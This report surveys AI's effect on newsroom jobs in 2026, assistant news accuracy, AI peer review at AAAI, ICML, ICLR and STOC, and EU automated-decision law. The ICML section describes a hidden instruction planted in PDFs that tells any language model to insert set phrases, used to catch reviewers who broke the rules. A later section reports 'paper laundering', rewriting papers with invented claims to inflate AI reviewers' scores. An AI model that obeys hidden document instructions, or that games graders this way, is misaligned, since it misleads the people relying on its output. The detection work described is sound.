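GB News, a right-wing British television channel, proposed in the summer of 2026 to cut as many as 90 of its 260 jobs. Pickard-Whitehead's *GB News to axe a third of its workforce* cites The Times for these figures and lists editorial, technology and HR among the departments affected. According to The New World's *GB News faces a swathe of job cuts*, a spokesman said that the channel led British broadcasting in "introducing ground-breaking workflows" and that the proposals built on this, but he did not mention AI. He promised new positions and no changes to programming, which might mean that software would do some of the work, or just that the remaining staff would work harder. After about 40 redundancies in 2024, a former employee recalled, the newsroom produced "fewer stories, done less well".

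GB News's finances could explain the job cuts even if AI played no part. The channel had lost £22 million in its last full financial year. Cutting 90 jobs would save about £4 million a year, assuming each one cost £45,000 a year.

AI had also harmed the channel by taking its readers. *GB News narrows losses despite 63% drop in website visitors* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the company's accounts blamed the fall on the arrival of AI in search. But most of the channel's revenue comes from television advertising. Digital's share of revenue fell from 29% to 21%, which would be a drop from about £4.4 million to £3.7 million over seven months if the earlier share applied to the same months of 2024. The lost readers therefore explain little of the channel's £10.5 million pre-tax loss in the later period. It is unclear how many people left after the staff consultation.

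The Associated Press (AP), a news agency that sells its reporting to other publishers, cut 60 editorial staff through buyouts and layoffs, according to *Journalism job cuts in 2026 tracked* (Tobitt, 2026). Its revenue from newspapers had fallen by 25% in four years. Big newspaper companies once supplied most of its income and now supply 10%. Two of the largest newspaper chains, Gannett and McClatchy, dropped the agency in 2024, according to *Associated Press starts offering buyouts to newspaper journalists* (Bauder and Lichtenberg, 2026). AP has meanwhile doubled its number of video journalists in the United States since 2022.

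AP's revenue from technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, tripled over the same four years. The journalists' union accused AP of choosing to "flirt with artificial intelligence" while getting rid of experienced staff, and said it had ignored a request to bargain over AI. But in its statement, the union did not name any task that AI had taken over from the people who were leaving.

The Washington Post cut more than 300 of its roughly 800 journalists in February 2026. It closed its sports and books departments and greatly reduced its foreign staff. Matt Murray, the executive editor, told employees that the paper's structure belonged to a time "when we were a dominant, local print product", Tobitt reports. The Post uses AI to summarise articles, but a summary tool cannot review a novel or report from Ukraine, and much of the work these journalists did has stopped.

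### McClatchy's changing explanations

McClatchy, which owns 29 American daily newspapers, is the hardest case to classify. In September 2026 it laid off more than 90 unionised workers at 17 publications, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future*. The Idaho Statesman lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the Miami Herald and the Tacoma News Tribune lost their city hall reporters.

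Management told staff that it was adjusting to "changing subscriber interests", according to an email quoted by WKYU (2026). An unnamed person close to the executives told The New York Times that the layoffs were about business performance, not AI. When the Idaho union asked formally, McClatchy answered that inability to pay wages was not the reason. American employers who say during bargaining that they cannot pay may have to show the union their accounts, so the company had a reason to avoid that explanation.

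Two months later, the company's leaders spoke more openly about AI. Keierleber (2026), in *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*, obtained a recording of a 6 November staff meeting where the chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, described an "AI-native operating model". Under this model, AI agents would take over repeated tasks from people in core and other functions. Dorsey said the plan would also provide cash "to keep the business afloat".

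Before the layoffs, AI was already doing some work that editors used to do, such as fitting a story to its audience. McClatchy's "content scaling agent" turns reporters' articles into summaries and new versions. In April it wrote four of the company's top five articles, according to What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. In an earlier test, the company used AI to rewrite a Tacoma story about a golden retriever that rode in a motorcycle sidecar. Columbia Journalism Review notes that local readers of the original could tell that the dog lived in nearby Gig Harbor, while the AI version was written to attract clicks from the wider internet.

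Rewriting is therefore a plausible case of replacement, although some reporters say they lose time correcting the tool's errors. The tool cannot replace reporting in the same way, because it needs a reporter's account of a council meeting to summarise. Unless McClatchy finds another way to cover city hall, the work of a reporter who has gone is not getting done.

This loss also affects the other institutions that use AI, because reporters investigate them. A city hall reporter could write about the permit office with the missing bicycle racks, for example. Journalists asked Michigan's unemployment agency about its fraud findings before the courts stepped in. Journalists also revealed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews and the tests of an AI clerk in California. When a city automates its permits while its newspaper lays off reporters, fewer people at both are left to notice mistakes.

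### Why job losses are hard to attribute

Two other publishers mentioned AI when they announced cuts in 2026. Axios, an American news site, cut 11 newsroom roles in March. Its publisher wrote that the company was starting to see how AI could "automate some tasks to focus humans on our most consequential work". In October, the Telegraph in Britain announced up to 100 job cuts, less than four months after the German publisher Axel Springer bought it. Its chief executive wanted to turn the newspaper into a "global, AI-powered premium media and intelligence business" (Katz, 2026, *Axel Springer to Cut 100 Telegraph Jobs in AI Overhaul*). But *Telegraph cuts up to 100 jobs* (Brooker, 2026) reports that the message to staff also called for a simpler organisation and faster decisions, and an ambition to use AI does not identify which jobs it can already do.

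| Publisher | Jobs cut or at risk | Employer's explanation | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSN, 2020 | About 77 contractors, then dozens of staff | Redeployment of resources | Replacement inferred, on strong evidence |
| Axios, 2026 | 11 | Focus on expert reporting, with AI automating some tasks | Replacement partly stated by the employer |
| Telegraph, 2026 | Up to 100 | Simpler, "AI-powered" business | Replacement inferred, on weak evidence |
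| McClatchy, 2026 | More than 90 | Changing subscriber interests | Replacement inferred for rewriting, another cause for reporting |
| GB News, 2026 | Up to 90 | New workflows | Another cause, probably financial losses |
| Associated Press, 2026 | 60 | Fewer newspaper customers, more video | Another cause |
| Washington Post, 2026 | More than 300 | Structure designed for local print | Another cause |

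The six rounds of cuts in 2026 totaled about 650 jobs, and only the 11 cuts at Axios came with a statement that AI was beginning to take over tasks. These rounds are not a representative sample, but they suggest that replacement by AI explains a minority of recent cuts.

Employers' statements are poor evidence of whether AI caused job cuts. McClatchy's papers in Washington State and Idaho had ratified a contract in July that forbids the company to replace staff with AI, so naming AI in September as the reason for cuts would have invited a legal challenge. Axel Springer had the opposite incentive, because it had promised to invest in the Telegraph and job cuts would look less like a broken promise if they were part of a modernization plan.

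As with the permit office, a more useful check is whether software now does the work or nobody does. Bryan Clark, a columnist whom the Idaho Statesman laid off, said the union would watch for any attempt to replace the lost journalists with AI and would go to arbitration if it found one. A publisher could make this check easier by reporting how many original stories it ran before and after a layoff, and how many of them AI produced.

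AI can also reduce newsroom jobs by drawing readers away from news sites, even if it does none of the newsroom's work. In June 2026 McClatchy's chief executive, Tony Hunter, told staff that traffic to its newspapers had fallen by 40%. He attributed about half of the drop to people using AI answer engines instead of Google and half to the AI summaries in Google's results, according to Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?*. McClatchy is suing Google over online advertising, so he had a reason to blame it, but other publishers describe similar losses. If he is right, some reporters lost their jobs because readers switched to AI.

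Recorded journalism job cuts fell between 2023 and 2025, which suggests that AI replacement was not their main cause. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, counted about 6,000 cuts in Britain and the United States in 2023, at least 3,875 in 2024 and at least 3,434 in 2025. Language models improved greatly over those years, so cuts driven mainly by replacement would probably have risen. The totals are only a rough guide, because newsrooms that have already shrunk have fewer jobs left to cut. The large rounds of layoffs in 2026 may also reverse the trend.

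### A union that enforced human oversight

Journalists at Politico, an American political news company that Axel Springer also owns, stopped two AI products by using a contract their union negotiated in 2024. The contract requires the company to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before it introduces AI tools that would materially affect people's duties or could lead to layoffs. It also requires any AI used in newsgathering to follow Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

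Politico published AI-written "Live Summaries" of the Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate in 2024. An arbitrator found that they had appeared prominently on the home page without human editing and that nobody had corrected their factual errors, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). Politico also offered Capitol AI Report-Builder, which generated 500-word reports for paying subscribers and cited the journalists' articles. No editor reviewed these reports either, and the arbitrator said they contained "glaring errors". He ruled in November 2025 that Politico's use of both products had broken its contract with the union. These details come from the union, which won the case and had no reason to emphasise points in the company's favour.

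The arbitrator also wrote that AI, "as used in these instances", could not yet match human accuracy. That judgement concerned products from 2024, and current models would make fewer mistakes. But better models would not have prevented the breaches, because the company gave no notice and provided no human oversight.

NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that, after months of negotiation, Politico agreed to shut down the report builder and not to bring back the summaries. The union had filed its first grievances in August 2024, so it waited 15 months for a ruling and longer for the remedy. Its members could read the unedited text on Politico's home page, an advantage over most litigants who suspect that a judge or arbitrator relied on AI.

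Politico's contract protected human review but not the size of the staff, and the company cut 3% of its workforce at the start of 2026. Under the contract at the Sacramento Bee, a McClatchy paper, introducing AI cannot "directly" lead to layoffs. Ariane Lange, a reporter there, thinks the word "directly" leaves a loophole. For example, the company could cut staff in September for business reasons and expand its use of AI in November.

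These contracts are a form of explicit control, but the journalists won them partly because publishers still needed their work. A newsroom of nine has less bargaining power than one of 22, which fits the argument by Kulveit and colleagues that explicit control weakens when an institution needs fewer people.

### Newsletters for places without a paper

Some publishers use AI for work that nobody was doing. Patch, a network of American local news sites, sends automated newsletters that are most valuable in places with few or no local news outlets, according to Columbia Journalism Review. In a town without a newspaper, they don't replace an editor. The newsletters combine event calendars, posts from the neighbourhood app Nextdoor and items from other publications. An edition for Frederick, Maryland, led with the public meeting of an obscure panel on domestic violence, though a human editor might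 have chosen something else.

6AM City, another newsletter company, covers more than 400 American markets and has over two million subscribers. Its co-founder, Ryan Heafy, insists he is not trying to replace journalists (Owens 2025, *How a local newsletter company is leveraging AI*). This is plausible, since no company could afford a newsroom in every one of those markets. According to Digiday's *From fringe to frontline*, larger publishers have so far used AI mostly to save time, but some are starting to use it for new kinds of investigative reporting.

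Automated newsletters still need people to report the news. The Patch newsletters in Maryland took items from a high school newspaper and a national news site. If more local papers lay off their reporters, these newsletters will have less to collect, and instead of being a cheap addition to local news, they could end up replacing it with poorer coverage.

The Miami Herald, by contrast, hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" in 2025 to oversee material produced by AI. By July 2026, according to an anonymous colleague, that person was simply reporting on real estate.

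### When readers ask an assistant

A newspaper editor can put a story about the school budget next to the football results, so that people who came for one see the other. When someone asks an AI assistant about the football, the assistant chooses the facts and sources, no editor sees the answer before the reader does, and the school budget never comes up. According to survey figures in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), about 7% of people across 48 countries used AI assistants for news every week in 2025, as did 15% of those under 25.

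The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested how well AI assistants answered questions from real audiences. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and opinions wrongly attributed to the broadcaster.

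They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included claims that the cited page did not support. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

The assistants handled simple facts best. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of all questions, whereas a news editor who is unsure about a story can hold it until the next day.

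The journalists worked for organisations that compete with AI assistants for audiences, which may have made them strict. They did not rate human-written articles in the same way, so the test does not measure how much worse the assistants were than a newsroom. A journalist hurrying to report on an earthquake can also give an outdated death toll or leave out context.

In the BBC's own tests, the share of the assistants' answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. Current models are much better than the free versions of mid-2025, so the 45% figure should not be taken as today's error rate. The EBU wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025), but it is unclear whether a later round has taken place. More accurate answers would solve most of the problems the journalists marked, but would not give editors back the choice of what readers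 see.

Broadcasters may also take the blame for AI answers they did not write. In separate BBC research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. Gemini made such an error in the 2025 test, when it answered a question about Elon Musk by presenting jokes from a Radio France satirical programme as fact.

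## AI reviewers at scientific conferences

Scientific conferences are short of people to review papers. In computer science, conferences publish much of the leading research and choose it by peer review. Volunteers from the same field read each submission, describe its strengths and weaknesses and usually score it, and senior researchers then decide which papers to accept. AI has made papers quicker to write, so submissions have grown faster than the number of volunteers.

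The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 initial submissions for its 2026 conference, AAAI-26, about twice as many as the year before. It recruited over 28,000 people to handle them, nearly three times the size of the previous committee. It also ran the first conference-wide trial of official AI reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two written by people.

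### Sixteen reviews a minute

Software first converted each paper into structured text, which makes equations and tables easier for a model to read. An OpenAI model then examined the paper in five stages, covering its story (the problem and the claimed solution), presentation, evaluations, correctness of the mathematics and algorithms, and significance compared with earlier research. The model could run code to test calculations and search the web for related papers. It used its notes from these stages to draft a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims, and revised it.

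The organisers inspected output from an initial batch of 30% of the papers before processing the rest. The final step was review by exception, in which a person examined only the output that an automated check had flagged for problems such as text that revealed the authors' identities.

Generating all the reviews took less than 24 hours, or about 16 reviews a minute. It cost less than $1 per paper and under $23,000 in total, which OpenAI covered by donating computing credits.

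### Planted weaknesses

To test the system, the organisers had a language model add weaknesses, one at a time, to papers from the previous year's conference. For example, the model might overstate a conclusion beyond what the results supported. The system reviewed 783 altered versions, and another model judged whether each review had identified the added weakness. For comparison, the organisers also generated reviews with a single prompt instead of separate stages.

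| Where the weakness was | Damaged versions | Found with one prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

Dividing the work into stages helped. The system was best at finding errors and worst at noticing overstated significance. The significance stage found 53% of those overstatements, but the final review omitted some of them.

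The organisers did not give the damaged papers to human reviewers, so we don't know whether they would have scored above or below 64%. The test also counted only the planted weaknesses that the AI found, so a reviewer who complained about everything would score well despite being of little use.

### Why authors liked the AI reviews

The conference invited authors and committee members to rate reviews on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and received 5,834 responses, 2,009 about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. On average, the AI reviews scored higher than the human ones on six of the nine measures. Their largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points), raising points that the respondent had not considered (0.61), and suggesting improvements to the presentation (0.54) and research design (0.49).

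Human reviews did better on the other three. Respondents thought the AI was more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), make technical errors (0.22) and offer wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most common complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly, which fits the results for planted weaknesses.

Authors had a reason to rate the AI reviews more favorably, because those reviews contained no score and no recommendation to reject. They supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so any resentment of human reviewers would have widened the overall gap in ratings. Committee members preferred the AI reviews by a smaller margin than authors did. The 2,009 responses cover at most 9% of the AI reviews, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer.

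Committee members' views of the AI reviews in particular were more mixed. About 47% agreed that the AI had found concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught. A paper with both kinds of review would therefore get better scrutiny than a paper with only one.

### Did AAAI save any human reviews?

AAAI-26 added AI reviews without reducing the number of human reviews. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* promised authors that the system would not replace any human reviewers and that people would make every decision. Papers still received at least two human reviews in the first phase, and those that advanced received more. The trial probably added work, since committee members had another review to read and some complained about its length.

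Human involvement barely fell by the measures used for the permit office. The same people made the decisions and spent at least as much time on them. There is no override rate because the AI made no recommendations that anyone could overrule. Only 14% of committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, although people can find it hard to notice automation bias in themselves.

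The trial did affect the decision in two less obvious ways. Senior committee members could read the AI reviews when they chose which papers to reject in the first phase, but only authors whose papers passed that phase could respond. An author rejected early could not point out that the AI had misread a table, or correct mistakes in the human reviews. In the second phase, AI also summarised the reviews and discussion for the senior member who would make a recommendation. The summary could matter more than an extra review, because a busy person might read it instead of the discussion.

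Replacing some human reviews with AI is easy to justify financially. If each of the 22,977 papers gets two human reviews and a review takes three hours, which is a guess, replacing one of the two would free about 69,000 hours of volunteers' time at a cost of about 33 cents an hour. AAAI has shown that the system works, and AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has already adopted something similar. Its *Call for Papers* for 2027 scheduled the release of an "AI review" to authors in November 2026, without saying how much weight it carries.

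### Reviewers who broke their promise

At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), reviewers themselves reduced the human work in reviewing. ICML 2026 had two policies because researchers disagreed about how much reviewers should use AI. The conservative policy banned language models entirely, while the permissive one let reviewers use them to understand a paper and related work, and to polish a review. The organisers applied the ban only to reviewers who had chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

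In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe how they caught reviewers who broke rules on LLM use. They compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, picked two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. A person reading the PDF would not see the instruction, but a reviewer who uploaded the file to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form would probably submit both phrases without noticing.

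About 14 billion pairs of phrases are possible, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the right two by chance. The organisers put the probability of falsely flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. A person also checked each match, in case a reviewer had found the hidden instruction and was reporting it.

The conference caught 795 reviews that broke its ban on AI, about 1% of all reviews, by 506 people. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used AI in more than half of theirs. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because one of the co-authors had broken the ban while serving as the paper's designated "reciprocal reviewer", who reviews in return for having the paper considered.

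The organisers first reported in their post that 506 reciprocal reviewers were behind the 497 rejected papers. On 26 March 2026 they corrected this, explaining that 506 was the total number of reviewers caught and that only 398 of these were reciprocal reviewers for papers still under consideration. The other 108 had broken the same promise but had no such paper for the conference to reject. Because 398 people led to 497 rejections, some of them must have been the designated reviewer for more than one paper.

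The watermark missed many offenders. Before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period and was easy to avoid. It also could not catch reviewers who asked a model about the paper and then wrote the review in their own words. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses, in which 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% admitted at least one prohibited use.

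ICML also assigned some papers and reviewers to the two policies at random. The choice of policy had almost no effect on scores, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, though reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. This is reassuring about the permissive policy, but it does not show that AI has no effect on reviewing. If more than a fifth of reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, and some under the permissive policy did not, the two groups' use of AI differed less than the policies did. The permissive policy also allowed only limited help, so the experiment did not test what would happen if AI wrote the reviews.

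Enforcement also created work for people. Deleting the reviews left some papers with too few, and senior committee members may have had to find replacements. The organisers warned that reviewers whose own papers had just been rejected might stop responding.

### A fifth of the reviews at another conference

ICLR, another large machine learning conference, allowed reviewers to use language models when writing reviews for its 2026 meeting. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detection tool classed 15,899 of the meeting's 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, and a reviewer might read a paper carefully before asking a model to write up their notes. Still, this is stronger evidence of lost human judgement than the AAAI trial, which generated more AI reviews but clearly labelled them and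 added them to the human ones. An AI-generated review at ICLR took the place of a human review, and the paper's author might not have known.

Human involvement in ICLR's peer review could fall without the conference cutting any reviewers, because thousands of volunteers, each with too many papers to read, could privately decide to leave the reviewing to AI. Counting reviewers or reviews would not reveal the change, as with the minute-long checks in the permit office.

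### Too alike and easy to please

In a position paper presented at ICML, Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI should not write reviews at all. They say any automated reviewer must preserve the variety of opinions that a group of experts provides and must not let authors raise their scores without improving the science. They find that current systems fail both requirements.

To measure how much reviews of the same paper varied, the researchers converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and wording, then calculated how closely each pair matched. A score near 1 means two reviews are nearly the same. A paper's score is the average over all pairs of its reviews, so a paper with four reviews has six pairs. Across 60 ICLR papers, the average score was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for reviews the researchers generated with AI.

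AI reviews of different papers were also more alike than human reviews were. The average similarity across papers was 0.470 for human reviews, 0.553 for Anthropic's Claude and 0.646 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle", which suits almost any paper and shows little sign of close reading, in reviews of 21.7% of the papers. Even the most common phrases in the real ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

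The difference was much smaller among the reviews that people had submitted to ICLR, at 0.486 for those classed as fully AI-generated and 0.467 for the rest. The reviewers may have used different models and prompts, which would add some variety. A single AI system running a whole conference would lack that source of variety.

Variety among reviewers makes it less likely that they will all miss the same flaw. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of missing a serious flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 6.4% of the time. If the reviewers are three copies of one model with the same blind spot, they will all miss it close to 40% of the time, and their agreement will make the paper look sound.

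Disagreement between human reviewers is not always useful. An experiment at the NeurIPS conference in 2021 found that about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from another set of reviewers. Some of that difference comes from expertise and some from luck. Baumann and colleagues reply that errors by different people partly cancel out, while a model repeats its errors across every paper it reads. This is a good argument against replacing all the reviewers with AI, but a weak one against adding an AI review to two human ones, since the AI review may well include something that both people missed.

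### Paper laundering for 25 cents

The researchers tested their other condition by giving a language model a paper's text and an AI review of it, then asking the model to rewrite the paper. Nobody ran a new experiment or checked the result. The researchers call this "paper laundering", and it cost about 25 cents per paper. Across 24 combinations of prompts and models, it raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a 10-point scale.

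The rewriting mostly changed style, for example by adding words such as "robust" and "consistent", rather than making the papers clearer, which would arguably have justified higher scores. Most of the more substantial changes were inventions, such as interpretations that the results did not support. The experiment used only AI reviewers, so it does not show whether people would also have been fooled.

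Half a point matters most for papers close to the acceptance line. Once every author launders their papers, nobody gains an advantage, and the papers become more alike. Laundered papers were 6.5% more similar to each other than the originals were. Authors have less reason to launder their papers when a conference gives its AI reviewer no vote, as AAAI did.

The AI scores also correlated only weakly with human ones, at 0.15, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between different AI reviewers was 0.49. GPT-5.1 gave an average score of 7.3, Claude 6.1 and people 4.3. In the real ICLR data, an accepted paper picked at random had a higher average human score than a rejected one about 82% of the time, but a higher AI score only 71% of the time. This comparison favours the human reviewers because it measures a review's influence on the decision more than its insight into the paper.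 Senior researchers relied on the reviews to make those decisions and may have discounted the ones that sounded like AI.

Newer models may resist laundering better. Baumann and colleagues accept that this would be progress, but think conferences would still have to decide who is accountable when an AI review is wrong. They want organisers to test tools before using them, and describe two 2026 trials that do this. NeurIPS randomly assigned reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended help or with structured help, and had senior reviewers judge the results without knowing which group they came from. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, showed AI reviews only to authors, after their chance to reply to reviewers had ended, and asked them whether the reviews were accurate.

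### Help before submission

Before the deadline, ICML also offered authors private feedback from a Google tool on about 4,500 papers (Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, 2026, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*). No reviewer or organiser saw the feedback. Among the 869 authors who answered a survey, 31% of those with experimental results said the feedback had led them to run new experiments, and 35% of those with theoretical work said it had identified significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix.

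Those authors chose to take part and to answer, so the percentages would probably be lower among authors in general. But the program gives AI a task it seems good at, finding errors, and leaves people to decide what to do about them. It differs from laundering because many authors changed the research as well as the wording. If it works, reviewers will get papers with fewer mistakes and can spend more time judging whether the work matters.

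### Are AI reviews now better?

The case for replacing human reviewers grew stronger in October 2026, when King and Worthington reported in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews beat human ones on every measure they could construct. The human reviewers were well-paid experts whose work editors and authors considered unusually good.

Two earlier comparisons at medical journals had conflicting results. For 119 articles in BMJ Open, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. At a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without being told which reviews AI had written, and the AI reviews scored higher on five of seven criteria. The studies used different models and measures, so both findings may be correct.

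Even if an AI writes excellent reviews, replacing three human reviewers with it can be a mistake. A journal that uses one model to review every manuscript will miss whatever that model tends to miss, and authors can practise on the same model before they submit. Two human experts might each write a worse report and still cover more between them. But this assumes two experts who read the paper, and many authors no longer get that.

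### Judging which research is worth doing

A reviewer can point to a faulty equation, but nobody can check in the same way whether a research idea deserves years of work. Funders have to decide that from proposals, before anyone has results. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well AI models make this decision on proposals for AI safety research.

Claude wrote groups of proposals that answered the same question. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were very confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. A model passes on a pair if it prefers the proposal the researchers scored higher.

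In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, each model's result could be off by about 10 points, so even Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the top models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

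The 77% figure overstates how reliable the human standard is. Before discussion, researchers agreed an estimated 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% after they had talked and the organisers kept only confident judgements, and to 77% after the organisers also removed close calls. Funding panels cannot discard close calls, because those are the proposals they most need to decide between.

Fable 5 did much better on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, getting 69% right. If those 74 are among the 92, it was right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. A good proposal sometimes succeeds by improving on the question. The model's weakness may therefore be fairly specific, and developers might be able to fix it.

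### Conferences and journals for AI agents

The 2025 conference Agents4Science went much further than AAAI by using AI systems as both authors and reviewers. Baumann and colleagues, who used the conference's reviewer agents for their own simulated reviews, cite research finding that the agents agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.48.

MoltJournal is an experimental journal for autonomous research agents. Törnberg (2026), who designed and operates it, argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that rules made for human scientists may not work for AI agents, and calls for experiments to test them. Agents can produce papers much faster than people, and concern for reputation restrains them less because their operators can copy or replace them. He proposes that operators earn credits for adequate reviews and spend them on submissions. To address blind spots that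 reviewers share, he also proposes that reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and that they record their opinions before seeing anyone else's.

He would leave people to set research priorities and decide which risks are acceptable, and would hold operators responsible for their agents' actions. Agents that review other agents' papers do not replace referees at human journals. They would start to displace people if human scientists came to rely on the results, or if an ordinary journal adopted the same arrangement.

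It is unclear whether any established journal or research funder already makes decisions without human referees. King and Worthington call AAAI-26 the largest deployment of AI reviews to date, and note that other researchers had only recommended AI as a supplement. Their findings give editors a reason to go further, because willing referees are hard to find, which often delays publication, while an AI review arrives within a day and costs less than a coffee.

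The present evidence supports dividing the work between AI and human reviewers. In *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén (2026) argues that competent-looking judgement has become easy to produce. He proposes that AI should handle most checks of specific claims, such as whether numbers agree and citations are genuine, while people certify whether a finding is interesting and new. This matches the AAAI system's results, which were strongest on correctness and weakest on significance. Funders could gain less from this division, because grant proposals contain few results to check. Lovén also warns that AI help gives proposals the right vocabulary and structure without matching depth, which makes a quick human reading less informative too.

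### Twenty-five minutes with a human author

STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing, is trying to keep people involved by asking more of authors. AI can now help people solve important open problems they do not understand, and the organisers fear an influx of papers whose authors cannot answer basic questions about their own results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets out new rules for 2027, which the organisers describe as experiments.

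Each person may appear on at most five submissions. Authors must give their names and let the conference post their papers publicly. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. STOC's *Call for Papers* also requires authors' consent before a reviewer uses AI on their paper. Public posting removes one of the main objections to reviewers using AI, which is that uploading an unpublished paper to a chatbot breaks confidentiality. Reviewers must still evaluate the work themselves.

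The most unusual rule requires a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author appears on screen and explains the paper. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. The video does not prove that the speaker found the result, and the speaker could have memorised the explanation. But learning to explain a difficult proof for 25 minutes takes much of the effort needed to understand it, and nobody can do that for a hundred papers a year.

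The limits have not kept submissions down. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665. The total might have been higher without the limit of five per author, but that limit does little when many more authors submit. Submissions to ICLR, which does not have these rules, rose from 20,000 to 60,000 in a year.

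Watching every video once would take about 700 hours, or seven for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, but they must also evaluate twice as many papers as before, and the rules do not require them to watch the videos. They can also save time on the videos they do watch, because STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow a reviewer to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. A nervous speaker with a correct proof could therefore lose a place to a better speaker without any person having to read the proof.

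## Laws that require a human decision

In the European Union, an organisation generally may not refuse someone a loan or a benefit unless a person takes part in the decision, though no law requires a conference to have a person read a proof before rejecting it. The EU rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the bloc's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Britain inherited the rule and replaced most of it in February 2026, and the EU is negotiating changes of its own.

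### What Article 22 forbids

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, listed three conditions for the GDPR's restriction on automated decisions to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Stopping somebody's pension has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention as examples of decisions covered by the restriction.

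An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's rights, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. According to the CJEU, a law that authorises automation must provide at least the same safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

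The CJEU ruled that Article 22 of the GDPR, though worded as a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, prohibits them in principle, so an organisation can break the law even if nobody objects.

Public authorities rarely make contracts with the people they decide about, so they mostly need a law to fully automate those decisions. Since 2017, Germany has let authorities do this if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Under Article 22, a parliament can therefore still remove people from a process, but it has to do so openly. A European version of Robodebt would have needed a law that authorised automated debts and gave people a way to reach an official. The need for such a law might have exposed the scheme earlier, though Australian officials disregarded existing law.

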